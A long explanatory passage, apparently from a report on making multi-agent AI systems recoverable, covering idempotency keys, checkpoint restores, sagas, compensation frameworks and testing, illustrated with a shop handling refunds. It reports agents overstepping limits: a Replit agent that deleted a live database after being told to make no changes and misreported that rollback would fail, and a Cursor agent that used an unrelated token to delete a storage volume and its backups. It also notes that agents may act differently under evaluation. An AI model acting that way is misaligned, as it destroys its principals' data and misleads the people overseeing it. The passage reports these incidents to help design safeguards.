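Keys work only if the receiver supports them. In Li's simulation of ordinary services, only two of the eleven request types that needed a key accepted one. The shop should also find out how long the payment company stores keys, because the company may no longer recognise a request repeated from an old checkpoint as a duplicate.

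### When the restored agent writes a different key

This protection can fail if a language model writes the key itself. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) describes an agent that creates a key, transfers 500 dollars and then crashes. Its software restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The model then writes a new key, so the bank treats the second request as a separate payment.

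The test used Claude Code running the Qwen3-32B model and a simulated bank that used references to detect repeats. Duplicate payments occurred in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without a restore. Minimizing the model's randomness doesn't reliably fix this, because rounding differences in its calculations can still change its output.

An ordinary program would also pay twice if it picked a random reference after its checkpoint, so programmers save the reference first. With an agent, the model may generate the reference and the rest of the request together, so nobody has decided which parts must stay the same after a restart.

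Li's results suggest that models reuse keys quite reliably as long as they can see them. In sessions without a restore, agents repeated delayed requests with the original key 432 times without causing a duplicate. They changed the key only twice, and both changes caused duplicates. Li recommends that the software around the agent assign one key to each intended action and overwrite any other key the model supplies.

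In the shop, the refund service can do this by creating a key when it sets aside the 60 euros and saving it in the same database transaction. If the service crashes, it later finds the refund still pending and sends it again with that key. A restored B could still request the refund a second time, and if the order has enough money left, the service might treat this as a new refund. Each request should therefore include the complaint number and the item concerned, which B receives from the coordinator rather than generating itself.

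### Approvals that come back

Restoring an agent can also bring back an approval that it has already used. Suppose Petra approves one large refund with a single-use code. B uses the code, and then its software restores a checkpoint saved just before that. The code is in B's context again, so B might use it for a different refund.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether services would accept a code that had already been used. A service that checked only the code's signature accepted it again in both attempts. Two attempts are very few, but the result is unsurprising because using a code doesn't change its signature. A service that kept a list of used codes rejected every reuse.

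The list of used codes must also survive a restore. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored the database from a snapshot.

### Replaying the result or starting a new branch

ACRFence, the safeguard that Zheng and colleagues propose, would sit between an agent and its tools and log every irreversible action. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new request with the log. It would ignore details that normally change, such as the time or the reference, and look at those that show what the agent intends, such as the amount and recipient. The comparison has three possible outcomes:

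- If the request means the same as one in the log, ACRFence returns the recorded result without repeating the action.
- If the request differs in meaning, ACRFence blocks it and shows the agent the earlier entry. The agent can continue only by explicitly starting a new branch of the task.
- If the request relies on a used-up approval, ACRFence informs the agent before the call goes out.

The second rule is useful because people sometimes restore an agent to try something different. Ordinary replay would treat any departure from the original actions as an error, while ACRFence allows it but requires the agent to declare it.

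There is no evidence yet of how well ACRFence works, because Zheng and colleagues tested only the failures and had not built it. They acknowledge that the model that compares requests could misclassify them. For example, if a customer is owed two separate refunds of 20 euros, it might classify the second as a repeat of the first. A crash between a payment and its log entry would also still leave it unclear whether the payment had gone through. A key that the payment company checks avoids both problems, so ACRFence seems most useful for services that don't accept keys.

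### Five frameworks after a restore

Duplicate actions are one of the problems that can follow a restore. Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of their five systems, using DeepSeek-V4 as the model. They resumed each of the 1,735 runs from one random checkpoint. The table gives the share of runs with each problem, counting only cases that could affect the task's outcome.

| Problem after the restore | All | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B |
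|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint lacked something the agent needed | 67% | 86% | 95% | 73% | 82% | 0% |
| Saved parts came from different moments | 28% | 0% | 0% | 69% | 72% | 0% |
| The outside world had changed | 11% | 29% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 16% |
| The agent took a different course | 68% | 66% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 50% |
| The agent lost its record of an external effect | 2% | 5% | 2% | 3% | 1% | Under 1% |

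The second problem, a conversation that no longer matches the files, can be hard to notice. Suppose a coding agent repairs a file and tests it successfully. If someone then restores the old file but keeps the conversation, the agent still has a passing test result for a version that no longer exists. Cline lets users restore files and task history separately. Hermes restores the chosen files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation.

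E2B avoids the first two problems by saving everything in the sandbox at once, but the outside world can still change. Wu and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the systems, because the systems save checkpoints at different points.

The 2% in the last row is probably far too low for a shop, where refund agents frequently cause lasting effects on outside services. Few of the benchmark tasks had such effects, and most involved local files, databases or simulated environments.

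The researchers found 1,357 expressions in saved state whose meaning depended on the situation, such as "now" and "current state". These cause trouble after a restore, when "now" refers to a later time. They are easy to reduce, and the shop's software should save actual dates, order numbers and version numbers instead.

### Storing the result of every step

Durable execution goes further than periodic checkpoints by splitting a task into steps and saving the result of each one. After a crash, the software runs the task's code from the beginning, but for each completed step it returns the saved result instead of running the step again. A refund might look like this, where `step` is the function that saves and returns results:

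```python
decision = step("decide", ask_model)
key = step("key", new_random_id)
payment = step("pay", lambda: pay(decision, key))
step("record", lambda: update_ledger(payment))
```

If the machine crashes before the last step, the software reads the first three results from storage and runs only the ledger update. The saved results include the model's decision, so the model can't choose a different amount after the restart, and the key is saved too.

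Even with durable execution, if the software crashes after the money has left but before it saves the result, it will run the "pay" step again. The payment company can recognise the repeat because the key hasn't changed. Without a key, the software would pay twice.

The steps also need to be small. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, a single LangGraph step both paid an invoice and fetched the receipt. After the receipt request failed, LangGraph reran the whole step and paid the invoice again. Zheng and colleagues found user reports of repeated or wrongly reversed actions for all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

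Zheng and colleagues also point out that durable execution depends on the code making the same requests each time it runs. If a new answer from the model changes the next step, the saved results may no longer match the steps. The software therefore has to save every model answer that affects the course of the task. Changing the code while tasks are unfinished can cause the same mismatch.

Saved results can also go out of date. If a refund task stops on Friday and resumes on Monday, the saved copy of the ledger may be wrong, so the refund service must check the ledger again.

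### Errors that a restart brings back

Restarting an agent from a checkpoint works better after a crash than after a mistake by the agent, because the checkpoint may contain the mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for the first harmful error in 95 failed multi-agent runs, most from Who&When and the rest from the MAST traces. They estimate that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated the mistake.

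Someone also has to notice the error before deciding to restore anything. For each run, the researchers judged which controls would have both detected the error and reached the state it affected, and a run could count towards several controls.

| Control | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| An independent model that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| A task description and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
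| Checking beliefs against the actual environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping agents that make no progress | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1% |

The last figure is much lower than 35 out of 95, presumably because a checkpoint can't detect an error. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, but agents seldom acted on it. When an agent or tool did flag a problem, the usual response was to retry or make a new plan, and no response fully removed the faulty information.

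These are judgements about what would have helped, and nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. Claude, a language model, did the labelling, and people haven't yet checked a sample. None of the runs changed an outside system, so the study can't show which controls would prevent duplicate payments.

A restored agent needs some information from after the checkpoint to avoid repeating a mistake. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together but gives the agent a memory of its earlier attempts. For a refund, that memory should include every payment instruction the agent has sent.

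### Restoring one agent among several

When agents exchange messages, restoring one of them can leave its records inconsistent with the others'. If the coordinator sends B complaint 812 and the shop then restores only one of the two agents to a point before the message, only the other agent will have a record of it.

| Agent restored | What the agents remember | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | B has the complaint, but the coordinator hasn't assigned it | The coordinator assigns it again, perhaps to A |
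| B | The coordinator has assigned the complaint, but B never received it | Nobody deals with the customer |

A consistent snapshot is a set of saved states that could have existed at the same time. If it includes the receipt of a message, it must also include the sending. It can include the sending without the receipt, because a message may be in transit when the software takes the snapshot. In that case, the snapshot must also include the message itself, or the message will be lost.

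In 1985, Lamport and another computer scientist, Mani Chandy, published a way of taking such a snapshot without stopping the system:

1. The coordinator's software saves the coordinator's state and sends a marker to every other agent.
2. When another agent's software receives its first marker, it saves that agent's state and sends markers to all the others.
3. After saving its agent's state, the software keeps a copy of every message that arrives from another agent before that agent's marker. These messages were in transit.
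4. The snapshot is complete when every agent's software has received a marker from every other agent.

The method requires every message to arrive, and messages from one agent to another must arrive in the order they were sent. Like vector clocks, it misses channels that the software doesn't track. Wu and colleagues base their model of agent recovery on Chandy and Lamport's work, but they don't treat messages in transit as a separate part of a checkpoint, so their results provide little evidence about the loss of those messages. A small organization could instead pause all its agents between steps and save their states together with the queue of undelivered messages.

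When agents return to a consistent snapshot, even those that did nothing wrong can lose work. If each agent saves checkpoints independently, the loss can spread. Restoring the coordinator may require restoring B, which may then require restoring an agent that B has written to. The coordinator may also assign the work differently the second time.

Restoring only the failed agent and then bringing it up to date will often be better. To allow this, the shop can store the coordinator's list of assignments and the agents' messages outside the agents. A restored B would read that it still has complaint 812, and a restored coordinator would read that it has already assigned that complaint.

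Little established software exists for deciding which restores are safe. Ding and colleagues call rollback the most under-served capability in the research they surveyed. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) presents a checker that uses the record of past actions to return either every safe way to proceed or a proof that none exists. Computer-checked proofs support the method. However, it needs a complete record, and the measurements covered only 2 to 128 results.

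Files present a similar problem when one agent's checkpoint covers another's work. Zheng and colleagues cite a complaint from users of Cursor, a code editor with AI agents, that undoing one agent's changes also reverted those of unrelated agents. The same could happen to C and D if they shared a folder:

1. At 10:00, the software saves the whole folder before C edits a file.
2. At 10:05, D repairs a different file.
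3. At 10:10, an employee dislikes C's edit and restores the 10:00 version.

D's repair is gone, but D may keep working as if it were still there. Separate worktrees prevent this as long as each checkpoint covers only one of them. If C and D have to share a folder and each commits its own changes, the employee can reverse C's commit with `git revert` and leave D's in place. Git will report a conflict if D has since changed the same lines, and someone can then decide which of D's changes to keep.

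## Undoing what agents have done in outside systems

Restoring an agent from a checkpoint changes nothing outside the agent. If B has charged the wrong customer or deleted a file that another company stores, someone has to reverse the action in the system where it happened. Whether this is possible depends on the kind of action.

### Four classes of action

| Class | Examples | What remains after the reversal |
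|---|---|---|
| Restorable exactly | Changing a price in a database that keeps old versions | Nothing, unless someone has already used the new price |
| Compensable | Charging a card, or buying stock that the supplier will take back | A wait for the refund, perhaps a fee, and two entries on a bank statement |
| Reversible only for a time | Placing an order that the shop can cancel until dispatch, or moving a file to a bin that empties after 30 days | Little or nothing before the deadline, and possibly the whole effect after it |
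| Irreversible | Sending an email that someone reads, revealing a password, or deleting the only copy of a file | The whole effect, which the shop can only explain or make up for |

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for recovery from faults, uses three similar classes but has none for actions that can be reversed only before a deadline. A separate class is useful because the shop may notice a mistake too late to reverse it.

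How far an action can be undone depends on the arrangements around it as well as on the action itself. A deleted database can be restored exactly if there is a complete, current backup, but the deletion is irreversible if there is no backup. The agent may not know which is the case, and its owner may not either.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, an AI agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no more changes. According to his posts at the time, the agent told him that a rollback couldn't restore the data. He tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically keep development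 databases separate from live ones.

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, had a similar loss in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential problem in a test environment, found a token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume also held its own backups. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. Railway later recovered the data, and its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the company had also changed the command to delay deletions.

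The data was recoverable in both cases, but for a while both owners believed they had lost it. Lemkin's only evidence of the loss was what the agent told him. Crane had backups, but the command that deleted the data could delete them too. The shop should ask its providers what they can restore and for how long, keep a backup that its agents' credentials can't reach, and try restoring from it.

### The saga

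Restoring a backup doesn't reverse a payment or a booking at another company. The usual way to undo these is the saga, which the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987. An ordinary database transaction can cancel all its changes if something fails, but it may have to lock data until it finishes, which is impractical for a job that takes hours or involves several companies.

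A saga splits the job into short transactions, $T_1$ to $T_n$, each of which takes effect immediately. Every transaction that might need reversing has a compensating transaction, $C_i$. The system aims for one of two outcomes, either the complete job

$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$$

or a partial job followed by its compensations in reverse order:

$$T_1, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_1$$

In practice, it works as follows.

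1. The software logs each step before starting it, and logs the result afterwards.
2. If a step fails for good, the software stops and looks up which steps have succeeded.
3. It runs their compensations, starting with the latest.
4. If the software itself crashes, it reads the log after restarting and continues from there.
5. If a compensation fails, the software tries again. The compensation therefore has to be idempotent, or a customer could receive two refunds. If it keeps failing, a person takes over.

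Suppose a customer orders a lamp for 90 euros, and the courier turns out to have no delivery slot.

| Step | Action | Compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T_1$ | Reserve a lamp | $C_1$: release it | Nothing, unless the shop turned away another buyer meanwhile |
| $T_2$ | Charge the card 90 euros | $C_2$: refund 90 euros | The customer may wait days for the money |
| $T_3$ | Email the customer that the lamp will arrive on Friday | $C_3$: email a correction | The customer has read a false promise and may have arranged to be at home |
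| $T_4$ | Book the delivery | Not needed, because the booking failed | Nothing |

The software runs $C_3$, $C_2$ and $C_1$. This restores the stock and refunds the customer, but the first email stays in the customer's inbox. Garcia-Molina and Salem accepted this kind of result. A compensation reverses the meaning of an action as far as possible but doesn't necessarily restore the earlier state.

The shop could have avoided most of the trouble by reserving the lamp first, then booking the delivery, charging the card and finally sending the email. If the courier had no slot, the shop would only have had to release the lamp. Generally, the actions that are hardest to undo should come after the ones most likely to fail.

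As after a crash, the software may not know whether a charge went through, so an automatic refund could return money that the shop never took. Sah and colleagues tested their recovery method, EvoUndo, on workflows in which a service acted but its confirmation was lost. They deliberately gave it only a local journal of the agent's calls, so it could not query the service or use reversing actions. Among runs where the agent could do the task when no fault occurred, EvoUndo recovered in 43.9%, while an agent that blindly repeated its calls recovered in 42.8%. The models had only three and eight billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

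### Few systems can reverse anything

Unlike the programmer of a saga, the developer of an agent doesn't know its steps in advance, because the agent chooses them as it works. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* that developers can't reasonably write the recovery code by hand, because they would have to foresee every path the agent might take.

Little research addresses this problem. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works for their survey of agents with lasting state. Of these, 27, or about 6%, offered any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None reported how often recovery succeeded after state had become corrupted, or what resources it required.

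The count of 27 is too high if the question is whether a payment can be undone, because Ding and colleagues counted three abilities together: restoring an agent's stored information, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an external effect. They say the last is rarer than the total suggests. The exact number is also uncertain. When a second person coded a sample of 236 works, the two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as having rollback. The researchers did search specifically for work on rollback and related topics, so the count is probably not low because they looked in the wrong places. It covers only research and doesn't include commercial products that can reverse an action.

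### SagaLLM and STRATUS

*SagaLLM* (2025) applies the saga to groups of language-model agents. According to Perera and colleagues, a model first writes a plan, which a person approves. The model then turns the plan into a program that includes a compensation for every operation. If a step fails, the program runs the compensations in reverse order and the system makes a new plan. A separate agent checks the results against the task's constraints. The model chooses the compensations and their inputs, so it could, for example, cancel the wrong booking.

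Perera and colleagues ran SagaLLM three times on each of the five planning tasks its developers had used, and it succeeded in 14 of the 15 attempts. It did worse when they added failures that the task description hadn't mentioned. In one scheduling task where a machine had broken down permanently, SagaLLM kept making new plans. With its usual limits removed, it used 5 million tokens and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before stopping. In a real system, each of those could have been a cancellation at another company. These results come from a competitor, though, and Perera and colleagues tested a version they had repaired themselves, because they couldn't get the published code to work and its developers didn't reply to them.

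STRATUS repairs faults in cloud services. It has separate agents for detecting, diagnosing and repairing faults, and for undoing failed repairs. Each repair is a limited group of actions, and the software saves the state beforehand. Afterwards, it calculates how severe the service's problems are. If the repair hasn't met the standard, the undo agent reverses the recorded actions, latest first. This is meant to ensure that a failed repair never leaves the service worse than before.

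*STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) reports a success rate at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents on two benchmarks of cloud faults, AIOpsLab and ITBench. This rate measures how often the system fixed the fault, not how often undoing a bad repair fully restored the service. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, also gives only benchmark results for STRATUS, although it describes other operations agents that companies have used in production.

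STRATUS uses a calculation to decide whether to keep a repair, but models still diagnose the fault and choose the repair. The method also works only for faults that software can measure. A cloud service that gets worse may set off alarms or fail test requests, but nothing comparable happens when B refunds the wrong customer.

### Robust Agent Compensation

RAC adds recovery to an agent's tools without changing how the agent plans. It logs every tool call before and after the call runs. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the problem looks temporary, then asks a model for an alternative tool. If neither works, RAC uses the log to work out which actions depended on others, and compensates for all the completed actions, starting with the dependent ones. The agent then receives a summary of what happened and continues.

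Developers can tell RAC which tool reverses which, for example that "cancel flight" reverses "book flight". The people who make a tool can also include this in its MCP description, so that every agent using the tool has it. Otherwise, a model guesses the reversing tool and its inputs, as happened in most of the tests. With declared pairs and inputs, the rollback itself needs no judgement from a model.

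A more serious weakness is that RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a way to reverse it. Perera and colleagues explain that an agent would otherwise stop with an error over harmless actions such as printing a line of text. But this rule also classes irreversible actions as harmless. In the lamp order, if RAC had found no tool for correcting an email, it would have refunded the customer and released the lamp but left the false promise uncorrected. To prevent this, the shop would have to list its irreversible tools itself.

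The tests compared RAC with SagaLLM and with an ordinary agent, either with or without instructions on how to recover. These are the results on three tasks with failures that the description hadn't mentioned, out of three attempts each:

| Task | Model | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
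| | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| A machine breaks down permanently | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flight task is the most relevant because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings. RAC managed this in two of six attempts, and in none with the stronger model. Perera and colleagues suspect that the model hallucinated, or made something up. RAC helped with the weaker model but doesn't yet look dependable, and there were too few attempts to say much more.

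RAC often used much less time and far fewer tokens than SagaLLM. One planning task took RAC 15 seconds and 10,000 tokens, compared with 646 seconds and 250,000 tokens for SagaLLM. But on a set of telecoms customer-service tasks, RAC used more tokens, 176,000 to SagaLLM's 100,000. The paper also gives two different results for RAC on another planning task, three successes out of three in one place and one out of three in another.

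### POLAR

SagaLLM, STRATUS and RAC reverse actions after something has gone wrong. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) checks before an action whether its effects could be reversed, and blocks the action if they couldn't. The check uses a human-written list of how each tool's effects can be reversed. An exact reversal gets a high score, a compensation that leaves some loss gets a lower one, and an irreversible action gets 0. If an action is reversible only under a condition, such as a deadline, POLAR checks that condition against the current data.

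If undoing a plan takes a sequence of steps $\pi$, and $\phi(u)$ is the score of step $u$, the score of the whole plan is that of its weakest step:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

POLAR blocks any plan that scores below 0.80. A plan that charged a card (0.81, say) and sent an email (0) would score 0, so POLAR would block it. POLAR makes this decision without a model. But the people who write the list may get it wrong, and POLAR doesn't test whether the reversal works.

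Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Weaker models gained most on the airline tasks, where Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.35 to 0.46. Stronger models often did worse with POLAR. On the retail tasks, GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21, and POLAR blocked 150 of its attempts to return delivered goods, even though a customer may have asked for a return.

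The gains may not come from the list. On the airline tasks, a version that accepted only exact reversals blocked almost every change, because the airline's list contained none. That version still raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. Perhaps a weak agent does better when something stops it from changing bookings. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this, and that a task score doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

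| System | When it acts | What chooses the reversal | What still depends on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | After a failed step | A model, while writing the program | The plan, the compensations and their inputs |
| STRATUS | After a failed repair | The record of actions taken | The diagnosis and the repair |
| RAC | After retries and alternatives have failed | Declared pairs, or a model if there are none | Alternative tools and any undeclared compensations |
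| POLAR | Before the action | A list written by people | The choice of action, but not the decision to block it |

For the shop, declared pairs are the most useful idea here. The shop has only a few tools that change outside systems, so someone could write down in an afternoon how to reverse each one and which can't be reversed. CoAgent similarly requires tools to come with an inverse. The shop could then use a log like RAC's to run the reversals and a list like POLAR's to decide which actions need extra care, without letting the list block every return.

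### When another agent has used the result

Reversing an action is harder if other agents have already relied on it. Suppose one agent mistakenly cuts the price of a lamp from 40 euros to 30, and a second agent then takes 10% off for a sale, making it 27. Restoring the old price of 40 would have fixed the mistake before the second agent acted, but now it would also remove the sale discount. To get the right price of 36 euros, the shop has to undo the first change and then reapply the discount.

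The damage can also spread to other systems. Suppose a stock agent records a delivery of 20 lamps that never arrived. A sales agent sells four of them, and a purchasing agent sees plenty of stock and cancels an order with the supplier. Deleting the false record corrects the stock figure, but four customers are still waiting for lamps and the supplier order is still cancelled.

Sagas make this possible because each step takes effect before the whole job is complete, so other agents can act on a result that the saga later reverses. One protection is to mark such results as provisional and keep other agents from using them until the job is finished, at the cost of making those agents wait. If an agent has already used a result, the shop has to trace what followed:

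1. Block the false entry so that no more agents rely on it.
2. Search the log for every action whose agent had read that entry, then for actions based on the results of those, and so on.
3. Decide which of these actions were wrong. An agent may have read the stock figure without using it, so the log will usually list too many.
4. Reverse or redo the wrong ones. The shop could reinstate the supplier's order first, which might let it keep all four sales.
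5. Give a person whatever the software can't reverse, such as emails that promised delivery dates.

Step 2 works only if the log records which version of each entry an agent read. The step also gets harder with time. If two new actions rely on each affected action within an hour, a single mistake affects 2 more actions in the first hour, 4 in the second and 8 in the third.

Perera and colleagues recognise that an agent may fail after others have used its output. But RAC keeps a separate log for each agent, and the tests ran one agent at a time, so they don't show whether RAC can trace effects from one agent to another. RAC also reverses everything in its log. In the lamp example, that could mean cancelling four sales that the shop could still have fulfilled.

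Undoing an action requires permission, and the original agent's permission may have expired by then. Short-lived tokens make this likely, since an agent whose token lasted ten minutes can't use it to cancel an order the next morning. Ding and colleagues found no benchmark that tests recovery on shared state after the authority for an irreversible action has lapsed. The shop could set up a separate service that is only allowed to reverse past actions, and it shouldn't extend every agent's token just in case.

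### Holding back what can't be undone

If an action can't be undone, the shop can still delay it. Holding outgoing emails for five minutes gives the shop time to cancel them, which would have been enough to stop the false delivery promise if the courier had replied within that time. Railway's delayed deletion works the same way. The delay matters little for most emails, but it would be a nuisance when a customer is waiting for a login code.

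For more serious actions, the shop can require a person's approval. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) argues that controls for agents need to do more than allow or refuse a request. Other proposed responses include passing the decision to a person, postponing the action until a condition holds, changing its details, and rolling it back. In a partial implementation, the software took less than ten microseconds per decision, so it is not what makes approval slow, though Tallam hasn't yet tested the full system with live agents.

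The person is. If an action takes $t$ seconds, a share $q$ of actions needs approval, and approval takes an average of $W$ seconds, the average time is

$$t + qW$$

Suppose a refund takes 20 seconds and Petra takes ten minutes to respond. If she must approve every refund, each takes 620 seconds. If she must approve only one in twenty, the average is 50 seconds. Other agents that need the result may also have to wait.

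Approval is worthwhile when it prevents more loss than it costs. Let $p$ be the chance that an action is wrong, $c$ the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, $L$ the loss that the shop couldn't recover afterwards, and $r$ the cost of a review, including the delay. The shop should ask for approval if

$$p\,c\,L > r$$

If 1% of refunds are wrong, if Petra catches 80% of those, and if each review costs 1 euro, then approval pays for itself when the unrecoverable loss is above 125 euros. If the shop can usually get half the money back, approval pays for itself only on refunds above 250 euros. Being able to reverse actions therefore saves time as well as money, because the shop can let agents do more without asking. The calculation assumes that $c$, the share of errors Petra catches, stays at 80%, but it will probably fall if she has to approve hundreds of requests a day.

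Petra also needs accurate information, so the request should show the amount, the recipient and the current ledger entry, taken directly from the shop's systems. The agent's own description may contain the same error as its decision. The facts can also change while she is deciding. Ding and colleagues describe a design that rechecks the conditions just before a delayed action and blocks it if they no longer match what the person approved. The refund service already checks the ledger just before it pays.

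## Deciding whether the preconditions are met

Suppose the shop has given its agents separate identities and workspaces and has recorded how to reverse each kind of action. It still doesn't know whether any of this works. It can find out in a test copy of its systems, connected to the payment company's test service so that no real money moves. Five tests, with pass marks that would suit a shop whose agents pay refunds, could look like this:

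| Precondition | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Trace 300 randomly chosen actions | The tester names the right instance and principal every time |
| Identity | Revoke one instance while the others work | After one minute no service accepts its requests, and the others finish their tasks |
| Separate workspaces and shared state | Run conflicting tasks at the same time, 300 times | Every result matches a result of running the tasks one after the other |
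| Recovery | Stop an agent between a payment and its record, 300 times | Each customer gets exactly one payment, and the ledger shows it |
| Recovery | Reverse one agent's work after another has made changes | The other agent's changes survive, and a person gets a list of whatever the software couldn't reverse |

### Tracing actions and revoking an agent

For the tracing test, an engineer gives the agents a few thousand tasks and keeps a private list of who started each one. A colleague who didn't build the system then picks 300 actions at random from the payment company's statement, the ledger and the code history, because the agents' own log would miss any action that bypassed the gateway. For each action, the colleague uses only the shop's records to name the instance that acted and the principal it acted for. The engineer checks the answers against the list.

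The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes security in cloud computing, also wants the records to show what authority the agent had at the time, which environment it ran in and which policies applied. Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct whole workflows, including where somebody could have intervened, and measuring how long this takes. The time matters because a trace that takes a week is little use during an incident.

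For the revocation test, an administrator revokes A's access while A and B are both working through a queue of refunds. The shop records when each service last accepted a request from A. It should also check any helper agents that A has started, because helpers can keep running after their parent stops. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down an agent also shut down its helpers, and that each helper have a time limit in case that fails.

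As a further test, the shop can lower A's limit halfway through a task and see whether the refund service refuses the next request that exceeds it. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lowers its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation, but the agent checks its limit only at the start and closes the deal above the new one. The shop can also start an unregistered agent and see whether it is denied access. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies advise denying access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry, and regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running.

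### Comparing simultaneous runs with serial ones

The test for shared state needs tasks that conflict, such as an email and a chat about the same order.

1. The shop runs the two tasks one after the other, in both orders and from the same starting data, and saves the final state each time.
2. It runs them at the same time from that starting data. The test software adds pauses between one agent's read and its next write, so that the tasks really do overlap.
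3. It compares each final state with the saved ones.

The double refund for order 4417 would fail this test, since either serial order ends with a single refund.

The comparison should cover amounts, recipients and stored records, but not the wording of emails, which varies from run to run. If an agent refunds the wrong amount even when it works alone, the shop has found a different fault. Runs in which the tasks didn't overlap don't count towards the 300, since they would have passed without any protection.

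Larger groups are harder to test because $n$ tasks have $n!$ possible orders, which is 2 for two tasks, 6 for three and 120 for five. The shop can test all its conflicting pairs this way and check larger groups for loops in the order in which the tasks read data.

Reid and colleagues also propose injecting faults, such as delayed replies, malformed messages and conflicting tool results, at the points where agents hand over work or use tools. The organization then measures whether the system contains the fault, recovers from it or makes it worse.

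### Stopping an agent at the worst moment

In the crash test, the test software waits until the payment service has accepted B's payment, then stops B before anything reaches the ledger. It restarts B and counts the payments. It should repeat this with the service's reply lost, with the original request delayed, and with B restored from an older checkpoint. If the shop guarantees that recovery will produce a correct ledger within ten minutes, the test should time the recovery too.

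To test whether it can reverse one agent's work, the shop needs a case where two agents have changed the same things, such as the lamp with both a mistaken price cut and a sale discount. The lamp's correct price is 36 euros, which is what the agent that applied the sale discount would have produced alone. In general, the shop can find the right answer by running the second agent by itself from the same starting data, then compare the result of the reversal with it.

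The method doesn't work if the second agent acted only because of the first agent's mistake, for example by selling lamps that never arrived. In that case, the shop can only check that the software finds every affected action and passes the list to a person.

### What 300 successes show

A test without failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance that all $n$ trials succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a clean result only 5% of the time:

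$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against calling an operation safe just because nobody has been harmed yet.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
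| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A failure rate just below 1% may still be too high. A shop that pays 1,000 refunds a day could have nearly ten failures daily, so it may want 3,000 trials, which cost little if software runs them overnight.

The rule requires independent trials with two possible outcomes and a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* points out. Tests of agents can easily violate these conditions. If the shop tries 30 orders ten times each, and failure depends entirely on the order, it has run only 30 independent trials and can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 10%. The probability also changes when somebody replaces the model, edits its instructions or adds a tool, so the count should start again.

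One failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%. Getting it back below 1% would take roughly 470 trials in total, with no further failures. The shop should decide on the number of trials beforehand, because if it keeps testing until it gets 300 successes in a row, even a system that fails 2% of the time will eventually pass.

The result also applies only to the conditions tested. A low failure rate on ordinary orders doesn't predict the failure rate under attack, because attackers look for the cases that fail. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), part of the International AI Safety Report, found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time given ten attempts. ASD's ACSC also warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. This is less of a worry when the shop tests revocation and payment keys, because it is then mostly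 testing ordinary software.

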